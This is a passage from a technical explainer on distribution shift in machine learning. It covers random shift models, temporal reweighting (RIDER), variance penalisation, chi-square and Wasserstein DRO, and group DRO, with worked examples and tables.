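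Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that the variance formula can be derived without cutting the examples into pieces. The main condition is symmetry, meaning that if two events are equally probable before the shift, their probabilities must vary equally under it. The variation must also shrink to zero for events whose probability goes to zero, and the shift must leave probabilities unchanged on average. Any random shift that meets these conditions gives the formula above with a single unknown $\delta$, though the conditions do not guarantee a normal distribution.

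Symmetry is a demanding condition. Suppose a tenth of a shop's customers are rural, and a tenth have an account number ending in 7. Under symmetry, both shares vary by about 1.5 percentage points from one dataset to the next at $\delta=0.05$, but we would expect the rural share to vary more. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call the assumption strong, but note that it is weaker than the usual assumption of no shift. They also sketch a version in which the inputs shift at random while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Drift then depends on the variance of the expected loss given the input, so label noise that adds the same expected loss at every input raises the total loss variance without causing drift.

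### Predictable does not mean better

The normal distribution in the theorem is centred on zero, so a random shift is as likely to make a model's hard examples rarer as more common. The expected target risk of a fixed model therefore equals its source risk, whatever its loss variance. Low variance only makes the target risk easier to predict.

Models D and E from the previous section, whose losses have standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.20, show the difference. At $\delta=0.15$, the share of a group that makes up a tenth of the data typically rises or falls by 4.5 percentage points.

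| At $\delta=0.15$ | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Source risk | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Expected target risk | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of the drift | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Chance that target risk exceeds 0.40 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Chance that target risk is below 0.25 | 20% | 0.4% |

E is less likely than D to do very badly, but also much less likely to do very well. E is less likely to exceed any limit above 0.36 and more likely to exceed any limit below it. This threshold does not depend on $\delta$ and is the level at which the two worst-case lines crossed earlier. But the worst-case comparison favours E for every shift larger than the one at the crossing, whereas under random shifts D is still better on average however large $\delta$ is.

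The chance that E has the lower target risk depends on how much the difference between the two models' losses varies across examples. If the losses are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.20, and E overtakes D in 16% of shifts at $\delta=0.15$. If the losses are uncorrelated, E overtakes D in 33%. This chance approaches one half as $\delta$ grows but never reaches it.

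Random drift also limits what a test on source data can reveal about the target. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, calculate that $n$ source examples carry as much information about a target average as

$$\frac{1}{1/n+\delta^2}$$

examples from the target itself. At $\delta=0.05$, a million source examples are worth about 400 target examples. Further source testing hardly helps, because the remaining uncertainty, $\delta$ times the standard deviation of the loss, comes from the shift.

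A small group's average loss drifts more than the overall risk. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) shows that the typical change in a group's average outcome is $\delta$ times the standard deviation within the group, divided by the square root of the group's share of the data. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate both overall and within a group that makes up a tenth of the data. At $\delta=0.05$, the error rate typically moves by 1.5 percentage points overall and by 4.7 within the group. The overall error rate can therefore stay steady while error rates in small groups drift considerably.

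The expected drift is zero only if the choice of model did not depend on the random weights. Suppose the source and the target are both random variations on some wider population. A model fitted to the source also fits random features of the source that the target does not share, so on average it does somewhat worse on the target. This is ordinary overfitting, except that more data from the same source cannot remove it. In the same 2024 paper, Jeong and Rothenhäusler derive the expected excess risk, the gap between the fitted model's target risk and the lowest that any available model could reach. To leading order, it is proportional to $\delta^2$ times a factor that grows with the variance of the loss's gradient across examples. For a correctly specified linear regression with constant noise, this factor is proportional to the noise variance times the number of coefficients. Noise in the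 data thus affects the average target risk of a fitted model, although the loss variance of a fixed model does not affect that model's average target risk.

### Do real shifts look random?

The most systematic evidence comes from psychology. Jin and colleagues analysed 680 studies across 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. The Pipeline project tested ten hypotheses about moral judgement in laboratories where the organisers expected participants to confirm the original findings. Many Labs 1 repeated 13 well-known experiments at 36 volunteer sites.

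If shifts are random in the sense above, every average should move by a similar number of its own standard deviations. The visible shift in participants' age, gender, education, income and politics should then indicate the size of the shift that these characteristics do not explain. Jin and colleagues computed both for every pair of sites that ran the same experiment, and the unexplained shift was usually smaller. The random shift model predicts this for randomised experiments, because the researchers fix the chance of receiving the treatment and so remove one source of drift. For each hypothesis, the ratios of unexplained to visible shift were also roughly normally distributed.

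They then used the visible shift to predict results. They took all the data from one site and only the participants' characteristics from another, and built 95% prediction intervals for the second site's result by assuming that the unexplained shift was no larger than the visible one. For most hypotheses, these intervals contained the actual result about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals that ignored distribution shift missed the result too often. Intervals built by reweighting the first site's participants to resemble the second's also missed it too often, and sometimes did even worse than those with no adjustment. Worst-case intervals over a KL ball contained the result often enough but were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues had used the data to choose the ball's size.

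This supports the random shift model in a setting that suits it unusually well, since all the laboratories were trying to follow the same procedure. Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to similar settings. They note that the assumption may fail when, for example, one study recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged people.

Some evidence for the random shift model comes from other fields. In 2024, Jeong and Rothenhäusler compared gene activity in the brain's cortex with that in other human tissues, using 1,000 quantities, each computed from a random pair of genes. The standardised differences followed a normal distribution. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, found a similar pattern in five years of daily sales of 50 items at ten shops, where differences between shops were approximately normal but larger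 than sampling error would produce. In other datasets they studied, the model explained only part of the shift.

Rothenhäusler is a co-author of all these studies, so confirmation by other groups would be valuable. The checks also concern averages of the data, such as treatment effects and sales. They make it plausible that a model's loss behaves the same way, but they do not compare the drift of models with different loss variances.

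### Random drift over time

Shifts can also be related to one another. The gene data showed that some tissues differ from the average in similar ways, and data from neighbouring months may do so too. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, use this to decide how much weight old data should get in training. Their method, RIDER, lets each piece's random weight evolve over time. It then trains on the last $K$ periods, giving the period $k$ steps back a weight $\beta_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. The expected excess risk in the next period is proportional to

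$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(W^{T+1}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k W^{T+1-k}\Big)^2\Big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k^2\,\frac{m}{n_{T+1-k}},$$

where $W^t$ is a piece's weight in period $t$ and $n_t$ is the number of examples from that period. The first term measures how poorly the weighted mix of past periods matches the next one. The second is sampling noise, which is lowest when the training spreads its weight over many examples. Three common practices come out as optimal under different conditions.

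Pooling all data is best when sampling noise is much larger than drift. Every example then gets equal weight, because old data are nearly as relevant as new data and both are scarce.

**Relying on the latest period** is best when drift dominates and follows a first-order autoregression, in which each period's distribution keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous period's departure from the long-run average and adds fresh noise. With $K$ periods, the latest gets a weight of $\varphi+(1-\varphi)/K$ and each earlier one gets $(1-\varphi)/K$. For $\varphi=0.9$ and $K=50$, these weights are 0.902 and 0.002. The older periods are useful because their average approximates the long-run distribution, towards which the data tend to return. Using the latest period alone is optimal only in the limit as $\varphi$ approaches 1. With $\varphi=0.5$, about half of the total weight goes to older data.

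**Exponential down-weighting** gives each period a fixed fraction less weight than the period after it. It is best when lasting drift is mixed with disturbances that affect only a single period. These disturbances make the latest period an unreliable guide to the lasting drift, so it helps to average several recent periods. Here too, the optimal weights include a part spread evenly over all periods.

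Jeong and colleagues tested RIDER on portraits from American school yearbooks. The models learned to predict a pupil's gender from photographs taken before 1970 and were tested on later ones. The researchers took networks that others had trained by eleven methods, and used RIDER's weights to fit a new final model to each network's internal features. Average accuracy rose for ten of the eleven methods, including from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training and from 77.5% to 83.1% for a method designed to prevent forgetting. It fell slightly for group DRO, from 76.4% to 76.2%. Each figure averages only three networks, and several of the gains are smaller than the differences between those networks. The original networks were also not refitted for the comparison, so refitting without RIDER's weights may account for part of the improvement.

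In a second test, a linear model predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, with weekly updates between 2006 and 2012. RIDER had lower errors than pooling or using the last ten weeks, but its errors did not differ significantly from those of exponential weighting ($p=0.57$). Its estimated weights looked roughly exponential on average. This suggests why exponential weighting, a popular rule of thumb, works in finance, but gives little reason to replace it. Jeong and colleagues also report that RIDER forecast New York taxi journey times better than standard weighting did, and that estimating the weights with quantities that reflect changes in the relation between input and outcome improved the forecasts somewhat further.

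RIDER reduces target risk by choosing the training data better. It does not select for even losses, so its results are not evidence that models with even losses degrade less.

### Shifts that have a direction

Many real shifts are systematic rather than random. A hospital that specialises in older patients will have more of them every year, and a model that does badly on older patients will do worse there every year. The drift then has a predictable sign, so its expected value is not zero.

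The hybrid model of Jin and Rothenhäusler combines a systematic shift with a random one. The density ratio becomes a product,

$$w(x,y)=w_{\mathcal D}(x_{\mathcal D})\cdot\frac{W_j}{\bar W}\quad\text{for }(x,y)\text{ in piece }j,$$

where $w_{\mathcal D}$ is a fixed function of those inputs that shift systematically, such as age. For a fixed model, the expected degradation is then $\mathrm{Cov}_P(w_{\mathcal D},\ell)$. The random factor adds drift around this value in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss, now measured after the systematic shift.

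If model B's hard tenth consists of older patients, and specialisation raises their share to 15%, B's expected risk rises from 0.10 to 0.15. At $\delta=0.05$, random drift then moves the risk by about 0.018 in either direction. The variance describes only this smaller, random change.

Jin and Rothenhäusler correct the systematic part by reweighting the source data, as in ordinary covariate shift. Weights fitted to accidental differences in the inputs mostly add noise, so for the random part they instead pool information from both populations, relying less on the source when $\delta$ is larger. On three multi-site datasets, including the Pipeline project and American census data, this approach estimated target averages with lower error than methods based on reweighting alone.

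The method identifies inputs that shift systematically by looking for averages that have moved much further than $\delta$ would suggest. This works best when the systematic changes are large and most inputs drift only at random. The theory assumes that the systematically shifting inputs are already known, so it does not cover mistakes in identifying them from data.

The systematic factor depends only on observed inputs, so the hybrid model allows the relation between input and label to change at random, but not in a consistent direction. The model does not cover the retailer's "buy one, get two free" promotion, which reversed what a large discount indicated about a customer. It also does not cover inputs that never occurred in the source.

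## Training with a variance penalty: what is proved

Low loss variance makes a fixed model's target risk easier to predict but doesn't lower it on average. When we use a finite sample to choose between models, however, the candidate with the lowest average training loss often has that low average partly by chance, and chance can lower the average further when a model's losses vary more. Variance penalties were first introduced to correct for this, so most of the theory about them assumes that training and deployment data come from the same distribution.

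### Variance and the choice of a model

Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and write $\hat R_n(\theta)$ for a model's average loss on $n$ independent training examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true risk exceeds this average by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, except with probability $\delta$. That margin is the same for every model. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound whose margin depends on the model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

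$$R_P(\theta)\le \hat R_n(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{2V_n(\theta)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $V_n(\theta)$ is the sample variance of the model's losses. This is an empirical Bernstein bound, and a developer can compute everything on its right-hand side.

Models A and B from the opening example both average 0.10, with standard deviations of 0 and 0.3. On 1,000 examples and with $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.009 for A and 0.034 for B, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.039 for both. With 100,000 examples, A's margin is a hundred times smaller, but B's is only about thirteen times smaller.

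The bound can be made to hold for $N$ models at once by replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2N/\delta)$, and a version with larger constants covers infinite families of limited complexity. It then makes sense to pick the model with the lowest bound. This leads to sample variance penalisation, which minimises

$$\hat R_n(\theta)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{V_n(\theta)}{n}}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ERM. Maurer and Pontil themselves raise the obvious objection that the training average of a high-variance model is as likely to overstate its risk as to understate it, so there seems to be no reason to penalise the variance.

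They answer with a choice between two models. One always has a loss of 0.5, and the other has a loss of 0 or 1, with a slightly higher average. Suppose that average is 0.55 and there are 100 training examples. ERM picks the worse model whenever its losses happen to average below 0.5, which has a probability of about 13%. With $\lambda=2.5$, the average would have to be about 2.5 standard errors below 0.5, and the probability drops below 0.1%. If the gap between the models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, ERM keeps a roughly constant chance of choosing wrongly, so its excess risk cannot be guaranteed to fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The excess risk of the penalised choice is at most

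$$\sqrt{\frac{32\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell(\theta^*,Z))\,\ln(3\mathcal M_n/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{22\ln(3\mathcal M_n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where $\theta^*$ is a best model and $\mathcal M_n$ measures the complexity of the family. If a best model has zero variance, only the second term remains, and it falls roughly as $1/n$.

The penalty helps here because the steadier model is also the better one. If the variable model had a risk of 0.45 instead, ERM would correctly choose it in about 82% of samples, but the penalised method would do so in only about 7%. Maurer and Pontil concede that their method does worse when better models have more variable losses, but consider this a somewhat unnatural situation. But models D and E above are an example of it, since D has the lower risk and twice the standard deviation of E.

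The paper's simulation drew 10,000 sets of 500 models with random means and variances, and selected a model from each set. The penalty gave a consistently lower excess risk than ERM, but the improvement was small compared with the best models' risk of around 0.25.

### A penalty that can be minimised

Training is manageable when the objective is convex, because gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The average of convex losses is convex, but their standard deviation usually isn't. Suppose $\theta$ is a guess at a number $x$ that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the loss is $|\theta-x|$. The average loss is lowest at the median, 0. The standard deviation has a small peak at 0, minima at −0.25 and 0.25, and levels off far from the data. Maurer and Pontil left open how to implement their method efficiently, which they described as perhaps the most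 pressing question about it.

Duchi and Namkoong replace the penalty with DRO. They minimise the worst-case loss over a ball around the training sample $\hat P_n$, whose radius is $\rho/n$ in their convention and $2\rho/n$ in the one used here:

$$\sup_{Q:\;\chi^2(Q\|\hat P_n)\le 2\rho/n}R_Q(\theta)=\hat R_n(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}(\ell)}{n}}+\varepsilon_n(\theta).$$

The first two terms are the earlier bound for a fixed model, with $r=2\rho/n$, and $\varepsilon_n\le 0$ corrects for the gap between that bound and the true worst case. The correction is zero once $n\ge 2\rho M^2/\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}(\ell)$, where $M$ is the range of the loss. For model B and $\rho=5$, 112 examples are enough. Duchi and Namkoong also show that, with high probability, the bound is exact simultaneously for all models in a family that have a loss variance above a threshold.

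The left-hand side is convex whenever the loss is. Each distribution in the ball gives a nonnegatively weighted average of the losses, which is convex, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

DRO is the more sensible objective where the two differ. Model G has a loss of 0.55 on nine tenths of the examples and 0.05 on the rest, so its mean loss is 0.50 and its standard deviation is 0.15. If the standard deviation has a weight of 1, G's penalised loss is 0.65. Raising its low losses to 0.55 would reduce the penalised loss to 0.55, so the objective improves when the model gets worse on its easy examples. DRO with the corresponding radius gives 0.55 both before and after this change. Raising an example's loss can never lower the DRO objective, because no example can have a negative weight.

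Computing the worst-case weights requires the losses of all training examples, which is slow for large datasets. A small batch is faster to process, but its worst-case loss is on average lower than that of the full data, so its gradients are biased. Levy and colleagues bound this bias and find it negligible in their experiments, even with batches of ten. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than full-batch methods.

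### The finite-sample guarantee

Suppose the training examples are independent draws from $P$, the losses lie between 0 and $M$, and the model is linear with $d$ parameters. For $n\ge\rho\ge 9\ln 12\approx 22.4$, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the robustly trained model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$R_P(\hat\theta)\le\inf_\theta\left\{R_P(\theta)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell(\theta,Z))}{n}}\right\}+\frac{11M\rho}{n}$$

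with probability at least $1-2\exp(c_1 d\ln n-c_2\rho)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Robust training thus does nearly as well as the best available compromise between risk and standard deviation. If a best model also has zero loss variance, the excess risk is at most of order $\rho/n$. The same theorem gives the developer a certificate, since the true risk exceeds the minimised training objective by no more than a term of order $M\rho/n$.

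The guarantee is informative only for large samples. For the probability to be close to 1, $\rho$ must grow at least in proportion to $d\ln n$. With 10,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the last term is 0.025 even at the smallest permitted $\rho$. The theorem is more useful for understanding how errors shrink than for certifying a particular model.

Standard bounds for ERM are similar but contain $M R_P(\theta)$ in place of the variance. The variance of a loss between 0 and $M$ is never larger than $M R_P(\theta)$ and is sometimes much smaller, so the robust bound can be tighter. But a tighter upper bound does not prove that the method is better, so Duchi and Namkoong also needed a case in which ERM demonstrably does worse.

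### Two median problems

Their case is an estimate of a median. A number $x$ is 0 with probability $p$, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model is a single guess $\theta$ between −1 and 1, with loss

$$\ell(\theta,x)=|\theta-x|-|x|,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad R_P(\theta)=p\,|\theta|.$$

The best guess is 0, and its loss is 0 on every example because the formula subtracts the error of guessing 0. Now let $p=1/\sqrt n$. With $n=10{,}000$, a sample contains about 100 zeros and about 4,950 each of 1 and −1. ERM guesses 1 if the 1s outnumber the −1s by more than the number of zeros, and −1 if the −1s outnumber the 1s by more than the number of zeros. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 100, so ERM makes one of these mistakes in about 32% of samples. Each time, its excess risk is $p=0.01$. For larger $n$, the probability is the same and the excess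 risk is $1/\sqrt n$.

With $\rho=3\ln n$, robust training has an excess risk of at most $45\ln n/n$, with probability at least $1-4/n$. At $n=10{,}000$ this bound is 0.041, which is useless because no guess has an excess risk above 0.01. The bound falls below $1/\sqrt n$ only at about 330,000 examples. But the method does much better than its bound, because at $n=10{,}000$ its guess moves away from 0 only if one side leads by about 840, which is more than eight standard deviations.

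Duchi and Namkoong describe the example as specially constructed. It depends on $p$ shrinking as the sample grows. If $p$ stays fixed, ERM returns 0 in almost every sample once the samples are large enough.

They also give a second median problem, in which ERM does better on average. The loss is $|\theta-x|$, where $x$ is 1 with probability $(1+p)/2$ and −1 otherwise. The best choice is $\theta=1$, but $\theta=0$ has a loss of exactly 1 on every example and so has no variance. With $p=1/\sqrt n$, ERM returns −1 in about 16% of samples, for an excess risk of $2p$, and returns 1 in the rest. Robust training with the same $\rho$ as before returns 0 nearly every time, for an excess risk of $p$. This avoids ERM's worst outcome, but ERM's average excess risk is only about $0.32p$.

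### The cost in ordinary problems

Neither median problem is smooth, since the absolute error has a kink. For smooth losses and a fixed number of parameters, Duchi and Namkoong work out what robust training costs as the sample grows. The estimated parameters have the same random variation as under ERM, but are also biased by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\rho/n}$. The bias depends on

$$b(\theta^*)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P(\nabla_\theta\ell,\,\ell)}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)}=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)\quad\text{at }\theta^*,$$

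which is how fast the standard deviation of the loss changes as the parameters move away from their best values. If a small move would lower the standard deviation, robust training makes it, and the risk rises by an amount of order $\rho/n$.

For example, suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, and a model estimates the mean by minimising half the squared error. ERM returns the sample average, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. The longest waits have the highest losses, so robust training gives them more weight, and its estimate is too high by about $\sqrt{\rho/n}$. At $\rho=4$ the bias is two standard errors, and the expected excess risk is five times ERM's.

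In linear regression, the bias disappears if the model is correctly specified, the noise is Gaussian and the loss is half the squared error. At the true parameters, the loss is then half the squared noise, and its gradient is minus the noise times the input. Their covariance is zero because positive and negative noise cancel, so robust training is as efficient as ERM in large samples.

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that a similar cost applies to a very wide class of methods. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of some modification of ERM, such as a penalty on large parameters or the size of a DRO ball, with $\lambda=0$ for ERM itself. Write $Y/\sqrt n$ for the random error of ERM's parameters, $K$ for the direction in which the modification moves them, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at $\theta^*$. In large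 samples, the excess risk is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}Y^\top HY+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}K^\top HK+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt n}K^\top HY.$$

The first term is the excess risk of ERM. The second is positive by assumption. The third has mean zero conditional on the first, so it only adds variability. The modification therefore increases both the mean and the spread of the excess risk. The extra terms become negligible if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ and dominate if it shrinks more slowly.

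Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can reduce expected error, and this is consistent with the result. Lam points out that the gain is of order $1/n^2$, whereas the excess risk is of order $1/n$. The theorem assumes a smooth problem, many examples per parameter, a $\lambda$ that goes to zero, and no distribution shift. The median problems are not smooth, and in correctly specified linear regression $K$ is zero, so the comparison is inconclusive. Still, with plentiful data and no distribution shift, a variance penalty can improve on ERM only if the problem has some special feature.

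### The experiments

Duchi and Namkoong began with a simulation designed to favour their method. The model had 50 parameters, and the parameter values with the lowest risk also had zero loss variance. With 500 examples and a moderate noise level, ERM's average excess risk was 0.0084, while robust training's was practically zero. As in the median problem, the standard deviation has a kink at the lowest-risk parameter values, so Lam's theorem does not apply.

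The first of two tests on real data was to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a protein at a given point. It used 6,590 examples, of which 1,360 were cut, and 50,960 features. The models were linear classifiers with logistic loss. Each result is an average over 50 random splits of the data, with nine tenths used for training and one tenth for testing.

| Method | Logistic risk | Overall error | Error on cut proteins (rare) | Error on uncut proteins (common) |
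|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| Robust, $\rho=100$ | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| Robust, $\rho=1{,}000$ | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| Robust, $\rho=10{,}000$ | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

On test data, the error on the rare class fell by about four percentage points, while the error on the common class barely rose. But the logistic risk, which is the quantity the theorem covers, rose by more than three quarters on the same data. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the rare-class error and the risk moved in opposite directions. The guarantee therefore does not explain the improvement in accuracy.

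In the second test, a classifier assigned Reuters news articles to four overlapping categories, after training on a tenth of about 804,000 articles and with the rest held out for testing. The rarest category was Economics, with 15% of articles. At $\rho=100{,}000$, recall for Economics (the share of Economics articles that the classifier found) rose from 67.6% to 76.8%, while precision (the share of articles labelled Economics that belonged there) fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. Across all categories, recall rose from 91.0% to 93.4% and precision from 92.7% to 94.2%, but the average logistic risk again went up. At $\rho=1{,}000{,}000$, precision for Economics dropped to 74.8%.

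The test data in both experiments came from the same source as the training data, so neither experiment measures degradation. The protein results allow a rough estimate of it. Suppose cut proteins grew from 21% to 50% of the data, while the error rate within each class stayed the same. ERM's error would rise from 6.4% to 11.0%, and the most robust model's from 5.7% to 9.0%. The robust model would degrade less because its error rates in the two classes are closer together.

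### A ball that shrinks

The theorem behind these methods bounds the risk under the source distribution and does not involve distribution shift. The ball covers the difference between that distribution and a finite sample from it. This difference shrinks as the sample grows, so the ball shrinks too, even though collecting more source data does not make a real change in the population any smaller. With $\rho=25$ and 10,000 examples, the ball allows a group that makes up 10% of the data to grow to 12.1%. With a million examples, it allows growth to only 10.2%.

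The settings that worked best in the experiments were far outside this regime. For the protein data, $\rho=10{,}000$ with about 5,900 training examples gives a ball large enough for the share of cut proteins to rise from 21% to 95%. For Reuters, $\rho=100{,}000$ allows the share of Economics to rise from 15% to about 71%. These experiments are better seen as tests of large-radius DRO without a shift than as confirmation of the finite-sample theorem.

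In their later paper on uniform performance, Duchi and Namkoong state that a radius that shrinks as $\rho/n$ is suitable for achieving low risk under the source, and a fixed radius for robustness to shifts.

### A fixed radius

With a fixed radius $r$, the guarantee against shift follows from the definition. If the target lies within the ball around the source, the model's target risk cannot exceed its worst-case risk over that ball. For chi-square divergence, Duchi and Namkoong write this worst case as

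$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2\big]}\right\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. When $r$ is small, the best $\eta$ lies below every loss, so all losses count and the formula equals the mean plus $\sqrt{r}$ standard deviations. As $r$ grows, the threshold rises and the lowest losses stop counting. At $r=1$, the threshold for model F is 0.35, which is still below all of F's losses. For model G it is 0.55, so the tenth of cases where G does well no longer counts. Fixed-radius DRO therefore penalises variance when shifts are small, but moves to penalising high losses as they become large.

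A developer has to estimate the worst case from a sample of $n$ points, and protecting against a wider range of shifts makes this harder. For chi-square, the gap between the trained model's worst-case risk and the lowest achievable one shrinks as about $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Divergences that penalise large density ratios less allow more extreme shifts. If the divergence grows as $w^{1.5}$ for large density ratios $w$, instead of $w^2$, the gap shrinks only as about $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes about eight times as much data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on these rates in the worst case.

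The guarantee bounds the target risk but does not show that it will be lower than under ERM. Duchi and Namkoong say that the formulation alone does not ensure an improvement over ERM for shifts other than the worst in the ball. They also regard the choice of divergence and radius as an open question. They suggest splitting the training data into deliberately different validation sets, for example by label or by size of loss, and using the variation between them as a guide to possible shifts. Benchmarks are needed to tell whether robust training helps on real shifts, and a later section covers them.

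### Bounds for a given target

Li and colleagues, in work from August 2026, bound the excess risk on a specific target distribution, $R_Q-J_Q$, instead of the worst case over a ball. For ERM, with high probability,

$$R_Q-J_Q\le L\,d_W(P,Q)+(J_P-J_Q)+O(1/\sqrt n).$$

Here $d_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which any available model's loss can change as an example moves. The first term is the harm the shift can do. The second is the difference between the lowest achievable risks under source and target, which no training method can change. The last is sampling error.

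They compare ERM with Wasserstein DRO and with robust satisficing, a method that starts from an acceptable loss instead of a set of distributions. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ equal to the lowest achievable training loss plus a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Robust satisficing then finds the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$R_Q(\theta)\le\tau+k\,d_W(Q,\hat P_n)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q.$$

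The loss may exceed the threshold under a shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. The fragility $k$ is at most $L$. All three bounds contain the same term $J_P-J_Q$ and a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$. They differ in the following terms.

| Method | Sensitivity to the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L$ times the distance from source to target | None |
| Wasserstein DRO | $L$ times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball | Worst-case rise, within the ball, in the risk of the source's best model |
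| Robust satisficing | $k$ times the distance from source to target | The tolerance $\varepsilon$ |

A larger tolerance lowers $k$ but allows a higher loss on the source. The DRO bound improves on the ERM bound only if the loss of the source's best model rises at a rate below $L$ within the ball. If it rises at rate $L$, the increase in loss within the ball cancels the benefit of the reduced distance.

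These bounds do not involve loss variance. They assume a limited range of examples and a bounded loss that changes gradually as an example moves, which excludes the 0-1 loss in general. One of Li and colleagues' examples shows that models with the same loss variance can perform differently under distribution shift. A model with one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 has a loss of $|1-\theta z|$, where $z$ is always 1 in the source and always some other number $a$ in the target. Every model therefore has zero loss variance on the source. ERM chooses $\theta=1$, which has zero loss on the source but a loss of 2 on the target if $a=3$. Wasserstein DRO with any radius below 1 also chooses $\theta=1$. Robust satisficing with $\varepsilon=0.6$ chooses $\theta=0.4$, which has a loss of 0.6 on the source but only 0.2 on the target if $a=3$.

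Which robust method has the better bound depends on what the developer knows about the shift. If the developer knows its size but not its direction, DRO can use a ball that just reaches the target. This removes the sensitivity term from DRO's bound, while robust satisficing keeps a term of $k$ times the distance to the target. If the developer knows the direction but underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the better bound, because its protection does not end at a fixed radius. Li and colleagues show that its sensitivity term is smaller than DRO's when the planned shift is at most a fraction $1-k/L$ of the actual shift. If $k$ is 40% of $L$, for example, the planned shift can be at most 60% of the actual shift. These results compare upper bounds, so the method with the better bound may still have the higher loss on a particular target.

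## Evening out loss across groups and environments

Developers often know enough about how their data may change to rule out many of the shifts in a divergence ball. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which the combination of tests that doctors order determines a patient's group. The groups' shares may change as clinical practice changes. If the mix of patients within each group stays the same, the model's average loss can rise only because the groups' average losses differ.

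### Variance within groups and between them

Let group $g$ have a share $p_g$ of the source data, an average loss $R_g$ and a loss variance $\sigma_g^2$. The loss variance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)=\underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R_P)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

Suppose the shares change to $q_g$ and nothing changes within the groups. The density ratio is then $q_g/p_g$ for every example in group $g$, and the covariance identity becomes

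$$R_Q-R_P=\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,R_g\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}\;\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R_P)^2}.$$

The variances $\sigma_g^2$ have dropped out. With only two groups, the two sides are equal whenever the group with the higher loss grows.

For example, suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are adults and 20% are children. Model H has a loss of 0 on half the patients in each group and 1 on the other half. Model K has a loss of 0.45 on every adult and 0.70 on every child.

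| | Model H | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Between-group variance | 0 | 0.01 |
| Risk with 20% children | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk with 60% children | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Model H has 25 times the loss variance of model K, but it does not degrade at all when the share of children triples.

### Group DRO

An average of several group risks cannot exceed the highest of them, so the worst mixture that group DRO guards against is a single group, and the problem is

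$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an algorithm that solves this while training on small batches. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights. Each step draws an example from some group $g$, raises that group's weight according to the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the model:

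$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\,\ell(\theta,z)},\qquad q\leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z).$$

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q=0.1$. After one update for each group, the weights are about 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same, 20 updates for each would bring the weights to 0.12 and 0.88. In practice, the second group's growing weight makes the model learn more from it, which usually lowers its loss.

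Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the group with the worst average loss at every step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that, for convex losses, the error of their gradual version shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. This version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

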